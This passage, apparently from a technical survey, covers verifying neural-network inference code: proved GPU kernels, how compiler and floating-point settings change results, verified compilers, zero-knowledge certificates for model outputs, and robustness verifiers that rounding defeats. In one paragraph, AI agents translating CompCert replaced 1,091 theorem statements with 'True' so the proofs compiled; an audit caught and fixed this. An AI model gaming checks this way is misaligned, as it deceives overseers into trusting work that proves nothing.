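By contrast, *LARK*, by Zhang and colleagues, assumes exact arithmetic in its proofs, so they can cover kernels that rearrange the calculation. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention in blocks and rescales its partial sums whenever it finds a larger score. That rescaling relies on the rule e^a · e^b = e^(a+b). The rule doesn't hold exactly in floating point, and it can't be assumed if the exponential is treated as an unknown function. With LARK, Claude Opus 5.5 proved the correctness of a FlashAttention kernel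 and four other kernels that combine several operations.

LARK's proofs also leave out overflow and quantisation, and its model gives the GPU unlimited memory, so a proved kernel could still write outside its buffers. The team altered nine of the ten production kernels before trying to verify them, so the proofs apply to the altered versions. One kind of alteration treats a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. Index width was the problem in llama2.c's matrix loop, so a developer would need to check such differences before relying on the theorem.

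The kernel that LARK rejected is a softmax from llm.c, Karpathy's project for running and training GPT-2 in C and CUDA. In this kernel, one thread reads an output cell that another thread may be writing at the same time. The read is harmless because the first thread discards the value, but LARK's rule against interference has no exceptions.

Much of this work could carry over to C, though the detailed GPU models would be of no use. TorchLean's definitions and the treatment of the exponential don't depend on CUDA. The loop in llama2.c would be easier to handle than a GPU kernel because it runs in a single thread. Someone would have to write a translator from C to Lean that correctly models C's integer overflow and pointers.

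### Deriving code or checking it

The four projects differ in what they prove and in what they leave to trust:

| Work | Code | Arithmetic in the proof | Main things to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* | C extracted from a proved program | Mathematical at the abstract level, with a float type whose rounding the documentation doesn't define | Why3, its solvers and the extraction rules |
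| George and colleagues | Networks defined in Lean | Real numbers, intervals or binary32 | The match between Lean's model and the hardware, and any GPU code |
| Browne and colleagues | New CUDA kernels | Binary32, with unknown functions for exp and similar | Both translators, the solver and VerCors |
| Zhang and colleagues | New and existing GPU kernels | Exact real numbers | The GPU model and the formal version of PyTorch's operators |

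Deriving code from a definition requires one proof per operator, which every network that uses the operator can reuse. But the derived program is usually a plain loop, and hand-tuned code can be much faster. Checking existing code lets people keep the fast version, but each new version needs a new proof. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 read 172.5 million tokens to verify the FlashAttention kernel. Computing time is cheaper than months of expert work, but people would not want to repeat this verification after every small edit.

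Some of the lost speed comes from the specification, because a rule that fixes left-to-right addition excludes the faster loop with eight partial sums per row. Browne and colleagues include the order of addition in their specification of matrix products, and they don't try to produce fast kernels. Even with a fixed order, a processor that handles eight floats at once can work on eight rows together, with a separate running total for each. The additions within each row stay in the same order, so the results match bit for bit. The weights may need to be rearranged in memory to make this efficient.

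Another option is to start with the simple program and speed it up through transformations that are themselves proved correct. Liu (2026) addresses this problem in *A Verified Approach to High-Performance Tensor-Program Optimization*, a doctoral thesis at MIT. Critical Software suggests an approach that takes less work, in which developers test an optimised program against the derived, verified one. This removes doubts about the reference program, but the usual limits of testing still apply.

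Checking can also fail on correct code. One kernel that Claude Opus 5 wrote for Browne and colleagues computed ReLU as `y <= 0 ? 0 : y`, which agrees with the specification on every input. The automatic prover couldn't prove that this form was equivalent to the specification's definition, so the model had to rewrite the line. People who derive code avoid some of this work because they write the program and the definition to fit each other.

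### A complete language-model engine

None of these projects verifies a complete language-model engine in C against a specification. The Why3 files go no further than a logistic regression, and each GPU proof covers a single kernel. Together, the production kernels that Zhang and colleagues verified cover nearly every kind of operation in a llama2.c layer, including normalisation, the rotation that encodes position, the non-linear step in the second half of the layer, attention and a matrix product with quantised weights. However, these kernels come from different projects, run on GPUs and have proofs only for exact arithmetic.

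A proof for run.c would also have to cover the state that the engine keeps between tokens. ONNX defines a model for inference as a stateless function, apart from random numbers, whereas llama2.c stores keys and values in a cache. The specification could define the logits as a function of all the tokens so far. The proof would then need to show, as an invariant of the loop over tokens, that before the engine processes position t, the cache holds the correct key and value for every earlier position in every layer. Verifying the matrix product and the softmax separately would not be enough, because an engine that used both could still write a key to the wrong row and give wrong answers.

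The parts of run.c outside the network need their own specifications, because PyTorch's description of the layers doesn't cover them. These specifications would have to define which bytes in the model file belong to each tensor, how text becomes tokens and how the program draws random numbers. The tokeniser may be the most awkward part to specify, because someone would first have to decide the correct tokens for every possible string of bytes.

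## Does a proof about the C source hold for the program that runs?

A proof about the C source holds for the running program only if the machine instructions behave as the source specifies. A compiler produces those instructions from the C code, and the program usually also uses a maths library that somebody else compiled. Ordinary compilers such as GCC and Clang come with no proof that their output behaves as the source specifies, and some of their settings change floating-point results by design.

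### One sum, three results

Suppose a row of the matrix-vector loop has the weights −16,785,408, 4,097 and 0.5, and the inputs are 1, 4,097 and 1. The second product is exactly 16,785,409, so the exact answer is 1.5. But binary32 has only even integers in this range, and the result depends on how the compiler translates the loop:

| Translation | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate multiplications and additions, in order | The second product rounds to 16,785,408 and cancels the first | 0.5 |
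| Fused multiply-add, in order | The unrounded second product leaves 1 after the cancellation | 1.5 |
| Two partial sums | The 0.5 disappears when it joins the first product, and the rest cancels | 0 |

A fused multiply-add is one instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds only the final result. It is usually more accurate, as here, than rounding after each step, but it violates a specification that requires every product to be rounded.

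The C standard lets a compiler combine the multiplication and addition in an expression such as `val + w[i * n + j] * x[j]` into one fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. This is called contraction. By default, GCC also fuses across statements, so storing the product in its own variable doesn't prevent it. Every 64-bit ARM processor has a fused multiply-add instruction, but GCC doesn't use one by default on 64-bit x86 because some older chips lack it. The same source and compiler can therefore give different logits on a phone and a laptop.

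Contraction can also make a result less accurate. The rotation step in llama2.c computes `v0 * fcr - v1 * fci`. If the two products are equal, ordinary arithmetic gives exactly 0. A fused version rounds only one of them before subtracting, so the result is that product's rounding error, and its sign depends on which product the compiler fused.

### Fast-math, threads and libraries

The `-ffast-math` option lets the compiler treat floats more like real numbers. The compiler can then reorder a sum, which allows it to keep eight partial sums and use vector instructions. Unless allowed to reorder, GCC and Clang add the terms in each row in their original order. llama2.c's build file offers a faster setting, `-Ofast`, which turns on fast-math.

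Fast-math also lets the compiler assume that no NaN or infinity occurs. Suppose a developer fixes the top-p sampling bug by checking the logits for NaN before sampling. The compiler may delete this check because it assumes the check would never find a NaN. The program can then once again read memory before the start of its array, even though the developer has proved the source code memory-safe.

Fast-math can also affect normalisation, where llama2.c computes `1.0f / sqrtf(ss)`. On x86, GCC can then replace the square root and division with an instruction that approximates the result, followed by a correction step. Intel and AMD processors return slightly different approximations, so the same executable can produce different numbers on each.

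Threads can change results from one run to the next. If four threads each add up a quarter of a row and the program combines their totals in order of arrival, the order of the additions depends on timing. llama2.c avoids this by giving each thread whole rows.

The installed version of the maths library can also change results. With fast-math, GCC may replace `expf` in the softmax loop with a less accurate vector version that handles several scores at once. An exhaustive test of the ordinary `expf` would not cover that version. If the vector version handles the first eight scores and the ordinary one handles the rest, two equal scores can get slightly different weights.

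| Change | Does standard C permit it? | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Fusing within an expression | Yes, unless the program turns it off | `-ffp-contract=off` |
| Fusing across statements | No | `-ffp-contract=off` |
| Reordering sums, assuming no NaN | No | Leave out `-ffast-math` and `-Ofast` |
| Splitting a sum between threads | Yes, if the programmer writes it that way | Combine the totals in a fixed order |
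| Using another maths library | Yes, because C sets no accuracy for `expf` | Build one chosen library into the program |

The line `#pragma STDC FP_CONTRACT OFF` in C source also forbids contraction, but GCC has long ignored it, so the compiler option is safer.

Fusing and reordering each invalidate a guarantee of bit-for-bit conformity, but some other guarantees still hold. The matrix loop remains memory-safe because no array index depends on `val`. The worst-case rounding bound for a dot product also still applies, since it holds for every order of addition and fusing only removes roundings.

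### What CompCert guarantees

Even with the right options, a bug in GCC could make it translate the program incorrectly. CompCert, an optimising C compiler, has a computer-checked proof that rules this out for most of the compilation process. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports a translation of the compiler from Rocq to Lean, describes the theorem. If compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, any observable behaviour of the assembly program is one the source program could also have. Observable behaviour includes the program's input and output and whether it ends.

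CompCert translates a program in many small steps, through a series of simpler languages. Each step has its own proof, which matches the states of the original program with those of the translated one, and the proofs combine into the final theorem. In one step, though, an unproved algorithm decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, and a proved checker examines each result. If the result is wrong, the checker rejects it and compilation fails.

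For floating point, CompCert uses Flocq, a Rocq library that defines IEEE 754 arithmetic exactly. The compiler doesn't fuse or reorder operations on its own, so the three-term sum above always gives 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover the results of maths functions. CompCert treats `expf` as an external call, and the theorem guarantees only that the compiled program makes the same calls with the same arguments.

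The condition about undefined behaviour means CompCert can't replace a memory-safety proof. In the matrix loop with more than 2^31 weights, for example, CompCert defines the overflowing index to wrap around to a negative number. The program then reads outside its array, which is undefined behaviour, and the theorem guarantees nothing after that point.

A proof about C source extends to the compiled program through the compiler's correctness theorem only if the proof and the theorem use the same definition of C. Proofs in the Verified Software Toolchain meet this condition because its rules are proved correct under CompCert's definition. The proof by Kellison and colleagues about sparse matrices therefore extends to the assembly code that CompCert produces. A Frama-C proof has no such formal link to CompCert, so anyone relying on the proof has to trust that the two tools interpret C the same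 way.

CompCert's theorem covers only the steps between reading the source text and printing the assembly code. The parser has a separate proof that it follows C's grammar, but the preprocessor, assembler and linker have no proof. Mixing compilers can also change a program's output. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 35 of the 37 differences in output arose when CompCert-compiled code passed structures to functions compiled by GCC, because the two compilers pass structures differently. The other two came from undefined behaviour.

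CompCert produces slower programs than GCC. On 29 small test programs, the versions built with GCC 15.2 took about 20% less time on average. In single runs of larger programs from the SPEC benchmark suite, CompCert's version took about 1% longer for the database SQLite, 1.4 times as long for the compression program Zstd, and 1.5 to 2.2 times as long for four scientific simulations. None of these programs is an inference engine. The gap could be larger for inference because CompCert doesn't use vector instructions to speed up loops and can't compile hand-written vector code. But part of the speed gained from vector instructions would come from reordering sums, which someone who needs exact conformity has to give up anyway.

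AI may make verified compilers easier to build and improve. The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years, but one expert directing AI agents moved the current version to Lean in about six weeks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent 24 hours improving the Lean version. It added three optimisations, including loop unrolling, proved each one correct and cut the running time of the small programs by 11.7% relative to the original CompCert.

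Automated proofs can compile without proving the intended theorems. An early audit of the translation found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with `True`, which is trivial to prove, and the code had still compiled. The agents repaired the statements before most of the proof work began, and the finished compiler produced the same intermediate code as the original on more than 18,000 test programs.

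### Proofs about machine code

Another approach is to prove the property for the machine code, without relying on the compiler, as Anthropic and Theorem did for 123 libraries. The proof then doesn't have to treat fused instructions and reordered sums separately, because the executable's instructions and their order are already fixed. If the executable also contains its libraries, the proof covers the exact version of `expf` that will run.

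A machine-code proof still relies on the specification, the proof checker, and a model of the processor and operating system. Leip argues that this is much less to trust than a definition of C and a compiler, and that the model needs checking only once for many programs. However, each executable needs its own proof, which may need repair if the compiler version or options change, whereas CompCert's theorem covers every program CompCert compiles.

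Leip's October 2026 result, from the security company Zellic and its partner V12, covers one 64-bit x86 program from when Linux starts it until it exits. The program uses glibc, the GNU C library, which executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching `main` as the simpler musl library does on RISC-V. The theorem proves that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. A run may instead crash in glibc's start-up code, but the theorem limits what the program can print before the crash.

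The proof assumes that the program runs in a single thread without outside interference, and that requests to the Linux kernel for memory always succeed. It also assumes the exact processor model of the team's test machine, because glibc uses different routines on different processors. Many fast inference engines also select their matrix routines by processor, so a proof for one processor might not cover the code that runs on another.

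The November 2026 proof about Signal is much larger. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, produced it in four weeks. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, people guided one agent in writing the specifications, while other agents searched for proofs on their own. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the proof's length as over three million lines instead of 6.5 million.

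The theorems cover a small command-line program linked with Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They show, for example, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. They assume that the basic cryptographic operations are secure and leave out key generation.

The team also put two old bugs back into test versions of the program and proved that each one violated a theorem. This is a useful check on a specification, because a theorem that was true of every program would also hold for the buggy versions. A developer could do the same for an inference engine by making the matrix loop skip the last column and checking that the specification no longer holds.

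Inference needs floating-point arithmetic and, for speed, vector instructions. Leip's model includes some of x86's AVX-512 vector instructions because glibc uses them to compare strings, but comparing strings involves no rounding. Signal's cryptography works on integers and bytes, so neither result shows that its model can handle the floating-point arithmetic in an inference engine.

IEEE 754 defines addition, multiplication and fused multiply-add exactly, so a processor model could reuse an existing formal definition of them. Approximate instructions, like the one for square roots, are harder to model because processor manufacturers promise only a maximum error. A proof that applies to several processors has to allow every result within that error.

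The GPU models by Zhang and colleagues are closer to inference code. People define and check the meaning of each operation before verifying any kernel, and the team compares the models with measurements on real hardware. The proofs that use these models assume exact arithmetic, so they can't determine which of the three results above a kernel would return.

### When the hardware fails

Every proof described so far assumes that the processor and memory work correctly. Radiation or a worn-out chip can flip a bit in memory, and a defective processor core can occasionally multiply two numbers incorrectly.

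The effect on a network depends on which bit changes. If the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 flips, the weight becomes about 0.50000006, which will rarely matter. If the highest bit of its exponent flips, it becomes about 1.7 × 10^38, and the next matrix product will probably overflow or be dominated by that weight. The program's instructions are unchanged, so a proof about them remains valid, but its assumption that memory keeps the values stored in it has failed.

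Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits. A checksum can detect a weight that changed after the file was loaded, but not a wrong multiplication. An operator can detect a wrong multiplication by running the same calculation on two machines and comparing the results, but this doubles the computation and requires both machines to compute exactly the same function.

### Checking each run

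A user who sends a prompt to a company's server can't see which program or model produced the answer. The company might use a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and a proof about published source code wouldn't reveal the switch. Zero-knowledge proofs address this problem for individual answers. The server sends a short certificate with the output, and the user can check it without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

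Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, present such a system for complete answers from GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. One of its main components is the sum-check protocol, which lets a server prove the total of a long list of numbers. Suppose the list is 3, 5, 2, 7 and the server claims a total of 17:

1. The server sends the totals of the two halves, 8 and 9. The checker confirms that they add up to 17.
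2. The checker picks a random number r, say 4. It extends the straight line from 8 to 9 to that point, which gives 8 + 4 × (9 − 8) = 12.
3. Both sides replace the list with one half as long by extending each pair of matching numbers in the same way. The pair 3 and 2 becomes 3 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −1, and the pair 5 and 7 becomes 13.
4. The server now has to prove that this new list adds up to 12, which it does.

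Each round halves the list, so a million numbers need about 20 rounds. The checker needs only the single number left at the end and doesn't calculate the shorter lists itself. It checks that number against a fingerprint of the data that the server fixed in advance.

A server that claimed 18 would have to send at least one false half, for example by sending 8 and 10. The line would then give 16 instead of 12, so the server would have to justify another false total in the next round. It avoids detection only if the checker picks a point r where the false line crosses the true one. Real systems choose r from an enormous range, which makes this extremely unlikely. For the products in a matrix multiplication, the server sends a curve instead of a line, but the argument is the same.

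Functions such as the exponential don't fit this method well, so DeepProve also uses lookup arguments, which prove that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

DeepProve certifies that the finished sequence of tokens is correct without reproducing every step of generation inside the proof, which avoids the demanding task of modelling the engine's memory. Gailly and colleagues report about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, which is 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier systems. Proving a 300-token answer from Gemma 3 therefore takes about three and a half minutes. Checking a certificate takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The system reaches 1,855 tokens a minute when the work is spread over several machines.

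The sum-check protocol uses exact integer arithmetic modulo a large prime, so a system built on it has to represent the model's weights and intermediate values as integers. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but the certificate applies to this integer version of the model. It doesn't prove that llama2.c, which rounds to binary32 at every step, would choose the same tokens. If the top two logits are very close, the two versions can choose different tokens even when both are working correctly.

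A proof system must also cover every operation that could change the answer. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026), which describes a rival system, points out that the open-source version of DeepProve available in February did not prove that reads from a tensor were correct. The first step of llama2.c is such a read, which fetches the current token's row from the token table. If nothing checks that step, a server could fetch the row for a different token and still produce a valid certificate for the remaining layers.

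A more general kind of system, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, proves that a particular compiled program ran correctly on a simulated processor. In principle, this could cover run.c, including its tokeniser and binary32 arithmetic. Benno and colleagues estimate that producing such a general-purpose proof takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as running the program. At that rate, proving a forward pass that normally takes 10 milliseconds would take between 17 minutes and almost three hours per token.

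Such a certificate covers the compiled program, so the user still has to trust the compiler. *evm.asm*, an experimental Lean project for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, avoids relying on a compiler by writing programs directly in RISC-V instructions and proving them correct before they run. The proof system can also have errors. The Ethereum Foundation reports previously unknown gaps in the formal verification of a virtual machine from the company Succinct.

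A valid certificate makes the server's compiler and hardware matter much less, because a miscompiled engine or a flipped bit that changed the answer should make the check fail. The user still has to trust the checking program, the cryptography and the computer that runs the check. The certificate proves that the answer came from the model whose weights match the fingerprint, even if that model gives bad medical advice.

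## Do guarantees about the mathematical network hold for the code?

Most network verifiers assume exact arithmetic when they prove properties of a trained network, such as robustness, so their proofs don't automatically hold for a C program that rounds at every step. For ordinary trained networks in binary32, the known failures involve inputs that barely passed the verifier's check or changes far too small to matter. But someone who chooses the weights can build a network that a verifier certifies on ordinary images even though the running program changes its answer within the certified distance.

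### How a network verifier bounds the output

Testing every nearby input is infeasible even for a small image. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image with 3,072 pixel values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^3072 possible images.

A verifier can instead push intervals through the network, much as abstract interpretation does with the variables of a program. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

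h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

The network answers "yes" if y is positive and "no" otherwise. For the input (0.5, 0.3), y is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the answer is "yes". To prove that the answer stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.1, the verifier works forward from the input intervals:

1. x1 lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 in [0.2, 0.4].
2. x1 + x2 lies in [0.6, 1.0] and x1 − x2 in [0, 0.4]. ReLU changes neither interval, because neither contains a negative number.
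3. The lowest possible y is the lowest h1 minus the highest h2, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The highest is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0.

Since y is at least 0.2, the answer is always "yes". The true range of y is narrower than the computed interval, because h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs and can't both reach the extremes used to compute it. If the network also subtracted 0.3 at the end, the interval would become [−0.1, 0.7], and the verifier could no longer prove that the answer is always "yes".

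More precise verifiers keep a formula for each neuron and substitute these formulas backwards. Here this gives y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 · x2, which lies in [0.4, 0.8]. Subtracting 0.3 leaves at least 0.1, so the proof succeeds. If a neuron's input z can have either sign, ReLU has no single linear formula, so the verifier bounds it above and below with straight lines. For example, when z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2.

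GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues' verifier, uses this method. It proved the robustness of a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. Such a verifier is incomplete, meaning it sometimes fails to prove a true property. A complete verifier is much slower but is designed to settle every case, typically by considering the positive and negative cases of each uncertain ReLU input separately.

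### Where rounding enters

The calculation above was exact, but verifiers are usually floating-point programs themselves. If the true lower bound on y is slightly below zero, a rounding error in the verifier could make it slightly positive and produce a false proof. The standard remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval is certain to contain the exact output.

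Rounding in the inference engine can still make a theorem about the mathematical function fail for the program. Suppose the verifier correctly proves that y is at least 0.0000001 in exact arithmetic, but the engine's result can be off by 0.0000002. The engine may then compute a negative y and output "no".

### Robustness claims that rounding made false

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that people can find such failures systematically. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. For each image, they did three things:

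1. They darkened the image until the verifier could only just declare it robust.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted variation of that image on which the network came closest to changing its answer.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels of that variation, without leaving the permitted range, until the program's answer changed.

They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an adversarial image that the verifier had ruled out. The least accurate implementation, which uses a fast method called Winograd convolution, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the most resistant failed in eight. A robustness claim can therefore hold for one implementation but not another, even when both use the same weights.

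In these failures, the network was already very close to changing its answer in the verifier's arithmetic, so a slightly larger change to the image would probably have changed the answer anyway. The result matters mostly to someone who treats the verified distance as an exact limit.

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of verifying robustness at a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has proved that such a reduction is large enough, and some networks may need a much larger one. An incomplete verifier already has some slack because its bounds are wider than necessary. One such verifier, CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it avoided these false claims. It did make false claims about a network whose structure and weights Jia and Rinard chose themselves.

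### When the engine adds in a different order

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that outward rounding does not solve the whole problem, even though it makes every interval a little wider than exact arithmetic requires. The paper distinguishes theoretical soundness, which means that the verifier's bounds contain the exact output, from practical soundness, which means that they contain the output of the deployed program.

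A sum of three numbers is enough to separate the two. The 64-bit floating-point format has 53 significant binary digits, so above 2^53 it can represent only even integers. Slides by Szász (2026), *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, list what happens when a program adds 2^53, 1 and 1 in different orders:

| Order of addition | 64-bit result | Interval with outward rounding |
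|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

As in the earlier binary32 example with 2^24, rounding removes each 1 in the first row, while every step in the second row is exact.

Suppose the engine adds in the first order and the verifier in the second. The verifier's interval contains only 2^53 + 2, the exact sum, so the verifier is theoretically sound. But the engine returns 2^53, which lies outside the interval. The engine might add in that order because of its source code, compiler settings or thread timing.

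A difference in precision has the same effect. The expression (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 evaluates to 0 in binary32 and 1 in binary64. A verifier that uses 64-bit arithmetic can therefore prove a bound that an engine using 32-bit arithmetic violates.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval methods, the usual way to achieve theoretical soundness, can give bounds that hold for the mathematical network but not for the deployed code. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of addition. They conclude that no leading verifier they know of guarantees the safety of the deployed network. The verifiers' past results on ordinary networks may still be correct, because ordinary training doesn't aim for such behaviour.

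One way to close the gap is to use the rounding error bound for sums, which holds for every order of addition. Adding three numbers takes two roundings, so the error is at most (1 + u)^2 − 1 times the sum of the magnitudes. In the 64-bit format u is 2^−53, and the bound for this sum is just over 2. If the verifier widens its interval by that amount on each side, the interval runs from about 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 and contains both results. A verifier that did this for every sum in the network would not need the engine's order of addition as an input.

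### Counterexamples that disappeared in C

Rounding can also make a network safer than its mathematical version. Manino and colleagues found signs of this when they reran published counterexamples on C versions of networks from VNN-COMP 2022, a competition for network verifiers.

Of the 208 properties found false in the competition, 206 had at least one counterexample that still worked on the C program. For the other two, all the published counterexamples failed: five for a robot-navigation network and six for a network that models an oscillating system. Manino and colleagues removed both properties from their set because they no longer knew the right answer. The C programs might satisfy these properties or violate them on inputs that nobody has tried.

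A failure rate of about 1% suggests that real-number verdicts usually also hold for the C code of small networks of this kind. But this rate covers only properties that the competition found false, because the others have no counterexamples to rerun.

### Lipschitz certificates

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a faster way to prove robustness. The method relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a straight-line (Euclidean) distance d never changes the output by more than L · d.

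For the small network above, multiplying the layers' constants gives a suitable L. The first layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most √2, ReLU never increases it, and the final subtraction multiplies it by at most √2, so L is √2 · √2 = 2. At the input (0.5, 0.3), y is 0.6, so moving the input by 0.1 lowers y by at most 0.2 and can't change the answer.

For a classifier, y becomes the margin, the score of the chosen class minus the score of another class. The certifier declares an input x robust for a distance ε if, for every other class,

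margin at x > L · ε.

An earlier certifier by Tobler and colleagues performs this check in exact fractions and has a formal proof that it is correct. Using exact fractions rules out rounding errors in the certifier, but the proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic. Since the method usually overestimates how sensitive a network is, Murray asked whether the overestimate was large enough to account for the network's rounding errors.

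Murray collected 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers, all at tiny distances. In binary32, these distances were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, whereas people normally certify these models at distances between 0.141 and 0.3. A separate search at those normal distances, starting from every certified test image, found no nearby image with ordinary 8-bit pixel values that would change the program's answer.

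Murray then changed the models' weights so that rounding errors in the output became about a million times larger. In real arithmetic, the models barely changed. The digit classifier's accuracy went from 98.40% to 98.33%, and 9,549 of 10,000 test images were still certified as robust at a distance of 0.3. But the search now found counterexamples for 24 of those images. For the altered versions of the other two models, it refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of each model's total. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

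A user who downloads a network and its real-number certificate from a stranger can't tell from the certificate which kind of network it is, because the margins and Lipschitz constants used in certification are nearly the same for both kinds.

### Adding an allowance for rounding

Using a larger L would not solve the problem. Rounding can make the output jump even when two inputs are extremely close together, so the jump isn't proportional to the distance between them. Murray instead keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds separate allowances for rounding. The argument goes from the margin the program computed at x to the margin it would compute at any nearby input x′:

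1. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin at x minus a rounding allowance, E1.
2. The exact margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x minus L · ε.
3. The computed margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x′ minus another rounding allowance, E2, which is large enough for every x′ within the distance ε.

The program's answer therefore stays the same at every such x′ if

computed margin at x − L · ε − E1 − E2 > 0.

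In the small example, if both allowances were 0.0000001, the left side would be 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.0000002, so the proof would still succeed easily.

The certifier computes the allowances layer by layer, using the same kind of analysis that produced the rounding bounds described earlier. It must also prove that no number overflows. The activation functions must not add rounding errors, which rules out tanh but allows ReLU, because ReLU returns either its input or zero.

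The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It also rejects some inputs that are probably robust, because the allowances assume the worst case. Murray measured this loss on six models, three of which classify handwritten characters or clothing and are trained on datasets called EMNIST and Fashion MNIST. HIGGS is a dataset from particle physics. This table gives the percentage of test inputs that each method certified in binary32:

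| Model | Distance | Ignoring the network's rounding | With rounding allowances | With allowances and a 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

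For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in 64 bits. It measures how far the 32-bit values are from the 64-bit ones and how large the numbers inside the network actually are, so the allowances can often be much smaller. The result is still a proof, because the certifier adds a bound on the 64-bit version's error.

CIFAR-10 loses by far the most because its images are large relative to the certified distance. The rounding allowance grows with the input's length as a vector, while L · ε grows only with the certified distance. A CIFAR-10 image has many more pixel values than an EMNIST image, so its length is about 207 times the certified distance, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST model has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

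Murray's theorems have computer-checked proofs in Rocq, built on LAProof. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, so a user must trust that it calculates what the theorems require.

### Verifiers for every order of addition

Müller and colleagues had already designed GPUPoly to cover every rounding mode and every order of operations, and Murray counts it among the verifiers that are sound for floating-point execution. In February 2026, Szász announced two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, and described their approach as the only one that could handle the networks that had fooled the other verifiers. That claim is hard to reconcile with Murray's assessment, and the work on the new verifiers was still being prepared for publication.

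Covering every order of calculation can also make a verifier much less useful. Murray ran GPUPoly on the five image models and measured the share of test images that the model classified correctly and GPUPoly proved robust. In 32-bit mode, the share was 90.46% for the MNIST model but at most 0.02% for each of the other four. Murray then modified GPUPoly to calculate in 64 bits and make a smaller allowance for 32-bit rounding, which was too small to be strictly sound. The share for CIFAR-10 was still only 3%, compared with 41.26% when GPUPoly ignored 32-bit rounding.

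GPUPoly adds an allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the layers. Murray's certifier instead adds its allowances to the final margin. On CIFAR-10, it reached 27.52% with the help of the 64-bit run. The comparison isn't exact, because GPUPoly limits the change to each pixel separately and so covered a smaller set of images.

### 16-bit arithmetic and integers

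Rounding matters far more when the models run in 16-bit floating point (binary16). Murray's counterexamples in this format involved distances between about 0.0004 and 0.009, thousands of times larger than in binary32. These are still well below the normal certified distances, but they no longer look negligible. Neither Murray's certifier nor the modified GPUPoly could certify any input in binary16.

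The proofs fail because the worst-case bounds for binary16 become useless on long rows, as they did for the 4,096-term sum earlier, so the failures don't show that 16-bit networks are fragile. The certifier rejects the CIFAR-10 model outright because its first layer adds 3,072 products. Murray expects certificates to become possible for engines that keep their running totals in 32 bits, but leaves that analysis to future work.

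A network that uses only integers avoids the problem because, as long as nothing overflows, the verifier can analyse exactly the function that the engine computes. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach, and complete, sound verifiers already exist for networks that restrict their values to +1 and −1. Many quantised language-model engines use floating-point scales, so they wouldn't avoid the problem.

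### What the engine still has to satisfy

Even a certificate that allows for rounding depends on how the engine calculates. Murray's main theorem assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest representable number and that very small results aren't automatically replaced with zero. TensorFlow violates the second condition in binary32, so Murray ran the models with other software. A C program can violate it too, because GCC's fast-math option can set the processor to replace these results with zero. Murray gives slightly larger allowances for this case, but they don't yet have a computer-checked proof.

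The order of addition matters less because the underlying error bound holds for any order. The Rocq proof covers only left-to-right addition, the order in llama2.c's matrix loop, but a developer who relies on the general bound could use eight partial sums per row and the certificate would still hold. The engine therefore doesn't have to match a specification bit for bit.

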